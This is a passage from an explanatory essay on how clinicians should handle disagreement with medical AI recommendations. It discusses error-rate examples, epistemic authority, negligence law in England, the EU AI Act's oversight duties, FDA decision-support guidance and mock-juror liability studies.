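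If the second physician's errors are independent, she is wrong about 33 of the disputed cases. The first physician and the system are both wrong in another 15 cases, which brings the total to 48 errors, less than half the number under deference. But if she repeats the first physician's answer in a random half of the disputed cases and judges the rest independently, nearly all the benefit disappears.

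To do better than deference, the second physician must be right in more than 61% of the disputed cases, which may be unusually hard. On chest X-rays where five radiologists split three to two, other radiologists matched the majority only 63% of the time. This shows how far a good doctor's score can fall on contested images, though the figure may not carry over to disagreements with software, since those radiologists were disagreeing with one another. A hospital should probably not tell the second physician which answer came from the clinician and which from the system.

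Kempt and Nagel admit that their rule gives up some of the speed that makes AI attractive. It also requires a second physician. Where patients have no doctor at all, they think the need for care outweighs their concerns about responsibility.

### A small clot and two reasonable plans

Pozzi and colleagues think all three approaches treat disagreement too simply. In their invented case, a 75-year-old comes to an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the digestive tract. A CT scan shows a small pulmonary embolism in one of the lung's minor arteries.

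Up to 30% of people with an untreated acute embolism die. The standard treatment is anticoagulant drugs, which stop clots from growing but make bleeding more likely. Small clots like this one may not always need treatment, especially in patients who bleed easily, and the guidelines are inconclusive.

The hospital has used a system called PE-TER for more than five years, and its recommendations are about as good as those of clinicians. (Pozzi and colleagues know of no such system for treating embolisms.) PE-TER recommends a full dose of anticoagulants. The experienced Dr. Parker prefers close monitoring without drugs, because the patient is stable and fears bleeding after earlier bad experiences.

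The clinician and the system agree about the diagnosis. Accuracy is a suitable measure there because the artery either contains a clot or doesn't, and a better scan might settle a dispute about it. Pozzi and colleagues note that accuracy is less applicable to treatment recommendations, and refer to PE-TER's "performance" instead.

Suppose that among 100 patients like this one, full-dose treatment would prevent three dangerous clots and cause three major bleeds. Treatment is then the better choice for a patient who considers such a clot twice as bad as a bleed, but monitoring is better for one who fears the bleed more. The system and the doctor could therefore use the same probabilities and still recommend different plans, and either plan could be described as cautious. The hospital could not find out afterwards which recommendation was right for this patient, because it would see the outcome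 of only one plan.

Holm makes a similar point about any decision about what to do. A treatment might prevent a patient from pursuing an activity that matters greatly to her. Her doctor can use statistics to estimate how likely that is, but not to determine how much it should count.

Pozzi and colleagues therefore want clinicians to look for the source of a disagreement before choosing a response. PE-TER may lack evidence that Dr. Parker has, or it may weigh the same evidence differently. She could reconsider her plan, collect more information or choose a short course of anticoagulants. The short course carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full treatment but can still cause a bleed, so this compromise isn't automatically safer than either plan. Whatever she decides, she should tell the patient about the clot.

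They also argue that a second opinion could waste time, because treatment for an embolism works only if it starts promptly, and that a second physician might recommend a third plan. The concern about time is less convincing in their own example, where Dr. Parker considers the patient stable enough for monitoring, so there may well be time to phone a colleague.

A more general objection to their view is that it gives a doctor on a night shift little guidance. They advise against any standard protocol and say that disagreement need not always be overcome, but the doctor still has to decide by morning whether to give the drug. They accept that deferring to the system, overruling it and getting a second opinion can each be right in some cases. Their best reply is probably that she can't tell which is right in this case until she knows what the disagreement is about.

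Some disagreements need a quick answer. In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma describe a 68-year-old whose physician suspects a stomach problem and plans an outpatient visit, while the software reports a high probability of a cardiac event and recommends admission. Even if the physician is right about the stomach, sending the patient home before testing the heart could be a mistake.

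The patient could also choose whose judgement to follow, and 30.5% of the German students agreed that the patient should. That seems right when the dispute is about how much to fear a bleed, but wrong when it is about whether a scan shows a clot. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that patients can't reasonably decide between two experts they aren't equipped to assess.

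### When both agree

Kempt and Nagel's rule requires no further step when the system confirms the doctor's diagnosis. Pozzi and colleagues object that the doctor and the system may agree for different reasons and both be wrong. They borrow the term "false confirmation" from Rosenbacke and colleagues, who worry that such agreement strengthens a doctor's belief in a wrong answer and discourages her from questioning it. Since nobody knows in advance who is right, Pozzi and colleagues think it is unwarranted to demand a justification only when the two disagree.

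When time is limited, it is reasonable for a doctor to spend more effort rechecking disagreements than agreements. In the first example, the 780 agreed cases contain 15 errors, while the 220 disputed cases contain 85 errors by the system and 135 by the doctor.

Still, the rule of disagreement will never reveal the 15 errors, and there could be many more of them if the system learned from doctors like her. A random review of agreed cases, as Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend, would show roughly how many there are. The doctor and the system may also agree on a treatment that the patient doesn't want.

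### A good record or good reasons?

These positions rest on different views about what justifies a clinician in believing a single output. Reliabilists think a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Durán and Jongsma defend a view of this kind for medical AI. As *Artificial intelligence, epistemic authority, and emerging risks in veterinary clinical decision-making* summarizes it, people can regard a system as reliable to some extent without seeing how it works, if it has been adequately tested, validated and overseen.

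Holm calls a similar position the Validation View. Its supporters point out that doctors use some drugs because they did well in randomized trials, even though their mechanism remains unknown after decades of research. Mishra, in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, also argues that doctors can use opaque models responsibly without explanations. He warns that replacing them with simpler models that people can understand may make the results less accurate, which would be a serious drawback in medicine.

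On the opposing Explanation View, a clinician needs to understand why the system produced this output. Holm defends this view for decisions that doctors and patients make together, although he allows that validation alone may sometimes be enough. A common objection is that explanations produced after the fact can mislead. When a heat map highlights part of a lung scan, a doctor will tend to assume that the model responded to whatever she finds important there. The explanation may also misrepresent how the model works. Holm replies that the ideal gas law also simplifies reality but still helps people understand gases, so a simplified account of a model could be a real explanation if it met the same standards.

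Reliabilists are right that a good record justifies some confidence, but when the clinician and the system disagree, two fairly reliable processes have given opposite answers. Confidence in the system's output should fall from 90% before the clinician forms her own view to 61% after she disagrees, even though the system has not changed. The system's record also depends on which patients the testers counted, a version of the reference class problem that critics of reliabilism call the generality problem.

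The system's reasons help most when the clinician can check them against the image or the patient. Otherwise they may only make a wrong answer more convincing, as some of CORA's citations seem to have done.

### Is the system an authority?

In *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025) argue that AI is not an epistemic authority in medicine, where an epistemic authority is a source whose superior position entitles it to tell others what to believe. They draw on the philosopher Dylan Mirek Popowicz, who thinks a doctor has authority because she has mastered a good method of inquiry, not because she has special access to the truth. She can tell a patient what counts as a good reason to accept a treatment. Kerasidou and Kerasidou say that medicine tests hypotheses and looks for causes, whereas machine learning finds correlations in data and can't check its results against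 anything outside that data.

Kerasidou and Kerasidou consider an objection from Alex London, who points out that doctors prescribe lithium to stabilize mood without knowing why it works. On this view, medicine could accept AI for its results too. Kerasidou and Kerasidou reply that medicine keeps trying to close such gaps, for example through randomized trials. They say that accepting something merely because it works may be practical, but that this isn't a reason to think it true.

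The reply only partly succeeds. A randomized trial can show that lithium causes patients to improve without explaining how, so trials also support London's position. Whether a patient has a clot is also a different question from what causes clots, and a correlation between a shadow on a scan and a clot in the artery can be an excellent reason to believe the clot is there.

Their conclusion is more plausible if authority means something stronger. Pozzi and colleagues use Arnon Keren's definition, under which an authority's statement gives people a reason to disregard any other evidence they have. A doctor who has just found a sore spot shouldn't disregard it because of output from a system that is right in 61% of disagreements, nor disregard that output because of a first impression. Pozzi and colleagues deny this kind of authority to both doctor and system, but accept that some outputs can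 be used on their own, such as those of software that screens for diabetic eye disease.

### Who has made the mistake?

When a clinician defers to a system that turns out to be wrong, some philosophers would say that the system is in error but has not made a mistake. A thermometer that shows 38 degrees when the patient's temperature is 37 is in error, because its reading differs from the truth. On this account, a mistake requires someone who is trying to get the answer right and is free to go about it differently. A thermometer meets neither condition, and nor does a neural network that can only compare an image with patterns from its training data.

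Even someone who thinks that AI is more than a tool would have to show that its task was diagnosis. A patient who asks what is wrong with her wants an explanation of her symptoms that leads to treatment or helps her live with them. A network that matches her X-ray to a label performs a different task, so its output can't be a bad answer to her question. This argument is stronger for image classifiers than for newer language models, which can take a history and propose explanations, although they may still be no more than tools.

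The distinction matters in practice because a hospital that blames the software blames something that can't apologize or make amends, and the people who could have prevented the harm may escape attention. Kempt and Nagel also argue that a system's accuracy doesn't release the physician from making her own diagnosis.

A wrong diagnosis isn't always the clinician's mistake. The mistake is hers if she knew that the system did badly on images from the old machine and followed it anyway, but it is the developer's if the developer knew and didn't tell her. If she followed a well-tested system, as a sensible policy would recommend, and nothing about the patient gave her reason to doubt it, perhaps nobody made a mistake. Even then, the doctors would owe the misdiagnosed patient an explanation and the right treatment.

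## What does the law expect of a clinician who follows or rejects a recommendation?

If a patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis sues for negligence, the court has to decide whether the doctor took reasonable care, given what she knew or should have known at the time. The law doesn't require her to have been right, so she can follow a wrong AI recommendation, or reject a right one, without being negligent.

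### The English tests

English courts start from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A patient had electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or restraint, and the convulsions injured him severely. Doctors at the time disagreed about these precautions, and the court found no negligence. Under the *Bolam* test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did as proper, even if other doctors would have done something else.

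In 1997, *Bolitho v City and Hackney HA* made clear that this body of opinion must also have a logical basis. A common practice can therefore be negligent if it makes no sense, for example, because new research or technology has made it outdated. Amelie Berz notes in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that courts have used *Bolitho* to question why doctors didn't use an available diagnostic technology when there was a small chance of serious harm.

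Dr. Parker, who wanted to monitor a small lung clot although the software recommended drugs, would probably pass both tests because the guidelines were inconclusive and she had a logical reason to fear bleeding. A doctor who followed the software would probably pass too.

### Does a better record create a duty?

Berz argues that doctors have no duty to use a system or follow its output just because it is statistically better than they are. A patient might argue that any reasonable doctor would have followed software that is right more often than doctors, but a system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the one who treated her. Even if it does, she would have to show that its advantage mattered in her own case.

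Courts have faced a similar problem with drugs. In *XYZ Ltd v Schering Health Care Ltd*, women claimed that oral contraceptives had caused their cardiovascular injuries, and the evidence came from studies of large groups. The court considered whether it was enough to show that the pill had doubled the risk. If a drug more than doubles a risk, more than half of the injuries among people who take it would not have happened without it, so it probably caused any given injury. But that reasoning works only with sound data about people like the claimant, and Berz doubts that AI developers usually have it.

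She would recognize a duty to use a system only under three conditions:

- *Regulatory approval*: the system may lawfully be on the market for this purpose.
- *Institutional endorsement*: a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance for England's health service, recommends it.
- *Operational transparency*: doctors can find out what the system is for, what data it learned from and where it performs badly.

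A doctor who didn't use such a system would then have to explain why. She could say that the patient refused or differed from those the system was designed for, but vague unease about AI would not be enough.

Berz also would not blame a doctor for rejecting an output unless the doctor could understand, in clinical terms, why the system produced it. This is the least convincing part of the proposal. Berz suggests tools such as saliency maps, but explanations can make wrong answers more persuasive too. An unexplained warning from a system with a good local record is still evidence, and it's hard to justify ignoring it without a reason.

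These conditions are a proposal for how courts should reason. Berz says that doctors have no general duty under current law to follow AI recommendations.

She also considers a doctor who stops investigating because a tool has failed to flag a brain tumour. If NICE recommends the tool and the patient is within its intended scope, relying on it would normally be reasonable. That reliance would be harder to defend if nobody had validated the tool on similar patients, or if the examination suggested a tumour. If the tool is known to do worse in a group that includes this patient, the doctor may have to tell the patient, because English law requires doctors to disclose risks that a reasonable patient would consider significant.

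### The EU's power to reverse an output

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the companies that supply high-risk AI and the organizations that use it. According to Berz, medical devices count as high-risk if an outside body has to assess them before sale, which is true of most diagnostic AI.

Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to stop the system, decide not to use it in a particular situation, and disregard, override or reverse its output. Under Article 26, a hospital that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

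Article 14 of the EU AI Act allows a radiologist to reverse an AI system's output but gives no criteria for when she should. The professional guidelines on overruling don't provide any either. A court would still have to judge her decision under national negligence law.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

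### Software whose reasons a doctor can review

In the United States, a clinician's ability to review a recommendation helps determine whether the FDA regulates the software that made it. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's current guidance on this exclusion is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is not binding and replaced a version from September 2022, according to National Law Review's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* (2026). The FDA commissioner presented the revision as cutting unnecessary regulation, but Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that it keeps many existing policies. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, add that the guidance never specifically mentions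 AI.

Software must meet four criteria to avoid regulation as a medical device. It must not analyze medical images or signals, it must work with ordinary medical information, and it must support a clinician's decision instead of making it. It must also let the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software when she diagnoses or treats an individual patient.

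A program that suggests an antibiotic could meet all four criteria if it shows the guideline it applied and the test results it used, so that the doctor can notice if a result is out of date. Software that marks a spot on a mammogram fails the first criterion however well its output is explained, so it remains a device that the FDA regulates.

The FDA therefore leaves doctors to review some software themselves and examines most of the image-reading software whose outputs they can't trace. This division is sensible, but its guidance doesn't cover what a radiologist should do when she disagrees with a cleared device's output for a particular patient.

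### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

Courts have decided few negligence cases about medical AI, so researchers ask members of the public to judge hypothetical ones. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues had more than 1,300 participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and another who had missed a chest abnormality. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI system was involved, whether it had found the problem, and whether participants learned its error rate.

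| Brain bleed case | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants knew how often its negative results were wrong | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. Jurors may have good reason to judge her more harshly when the AI found the bleed, because she dismissed a warning. But how much a warning should count depends on how often warnings are false, and Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right.

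*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a later experiment by the same group, tested whether the radiologist's workflow affected how people judged her. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who saw no bleeding on a brain scan that the AI had correctly flagged. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (75%) said she had failed in her duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when she had read it both before and after seeing the result.

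The study can't show whether jurors were impressed by the clinician's second reading or by her forming her own view first. Neither helped the patient, because the clinician missed the bleed both times.

### How people judge a doctor who followed the advice

In those cases the AI was right or had missed the same thing as the radiologist. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, also included doctors who followed AI advice before a patient was harmed. They repeated an experiment that Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) ran on 2,000 US adults for *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

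Participants read that a hospital's AI system had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. Her doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed her. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the woman received.

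| Participants | Standard dose, AI for it | Standard dose, AI against it | Nonstandard dose, AI for it | Nonstandard dose, AI against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

Among US adults, the rating was 0.42 points higher when the AI agreed with the doctor's choice, whichever dose the doctor gave. Among German physicians, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 0.76 points when the dose was nonstandard and by 0.24 points, which could be chance, when it was standard. Every group gave its lowest rating to the doctor who departed from both standard care and the AI's advice. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, accepting and rejecting its advice got similar ratings, apparently because the doctor could follow the AI or standard care but not both.

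Every average is above 4, the middle of the scale, so participants tended to find even the least popular decision reasonable. The result comes from one invented cancer case. Because Tacconelli and colleagues recruited their physicians from university hospitals, the physicians may also judge differently from court experts.

Participants in all these experiments also knew that the patient had been harmed, which the doctor couldn't have known when she decided. The legal test is supposed to exclude that knowledge, but jurors may still be influenced by it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* discusses this hindsight bias and quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that jurors find it hard to excuse an expert for missing an abnormality on an X-ray once somebody has pointed it out.

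### The incentive to agree

These results give a doctor worried about a lawsuit a reason to follow the AI, particularly when it recommends standard care. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

The incentive is lopsided because courts see only some of the disagreements. In the last section's example, the system flagged about 88 of 1,000 patients whom the clinician considered healthy, and 7 of those 88 were ill. If she overruled every flag, she would be right about 81 patients, who would have no missed disease to sue over. Any of the other 7 could sue, and the jury would hear that the software had flagged that patient.

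She can protect herself by ordering more tests for all 88 patients, which in that example was just worth the cost anyway. But if only 1% of patients had the disease, she would disagree with about 85 flags, and only one or two of those patients would be ill. Testing them would no longer be worth the cost, but a missed case would look just as bad in court. Baird notes that extra tests cause patients anxiety and discomfort, and that everybody pays for them.

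Telling jurors how often a system's flags are false might reduce this pressure. In the first experiment, information about false negatives helped the radiologist considerably. A hospital would need to know its own system's error rates to provide such evidence, and few hospitals monitor their systems well enough.

### Can a doctor oversee what she can't check?

A critic could say that a duty to oversee AI is empty if the clinician can't tell which outputs are wrong, even though Article 14 lets her reverse them. Making her responsible may then do little except give the hospital and the developer somebody to blame. Surveys cited in *From Assistance to Autonomy* suggest that the public mostly holds physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often blame developers and institutions.

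Some experimental evidence supports the critic. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as especially sensitive to a treatment. The physicians could see from the recoveries that the classification made no difference, but most didn't use this evidence to override the classification, even when the treatment didn't work for anyone.

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested whether responsibility makes doctors more careful. Ninety-six physicians in China diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2, and could revise their answers if they disagreed with it. Those told they bore full responsibility were right 59.6% of the time, compared with 59.2% in a control group. Those told they shared it equally with the AI's developers were right 49.6% of the time, though the drop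 could be due to chance. A fourth group, reminded about responsibility when they disagreed with the advice, was right 71.7% of the time.

The study had only 24 physicians in each group and no real patients, so the 71.7% figure needs confirmation. Doctors might also learn to ignore such reminders if they saw them every day. But the result suggests that the timing of a prompt can matter more than who is held responsible.

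A duty of oversight can require steps that a doctor can take without knowing the correct answer, and this is the best reply to the critic. She can read the scan before she sees the output, check that the system was built for patients like hers, arrange another test or a follow-up appointment, and write down why she accepted or rejected the advice. A court can judge each of these steps by what she knew at the time.

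Records matter because a patient can rarely prove what happened inside the software. Berz describes *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, where the court looked more favourably on a worker's evidence because the employer had not made the noise measurements the law required. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, a missing telephone log didn't count against the defendant because there was no duty to keep it. If a hospital deleted an AI system's outputs that it had a duty to keep, a court could look more favourably on the patient's evidence.

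The AI Act will require hospitals to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. The woman with the marked mammogram isn't due for another screening for two years, so unless other rules require the hospital to keep the log for longer, it could be deleted before anybody knows she has a legal claim.

Such a duty can also lead to paperwork that protects the doctor without helping the patient, as the mock jurors' response to the second reading shows. Courts could limit this by giving most weight to steps that might have changed the diagnosis. Another scan a few hours later could have revealed the bleed, so it would count for more than a note saying "AI result considered." When no further test could help, as with a prediction about a future stoma, the doctor has little left to oversee. The duty then falls mainly on the hospital, which chose the system and can count how often its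 predictions come true.
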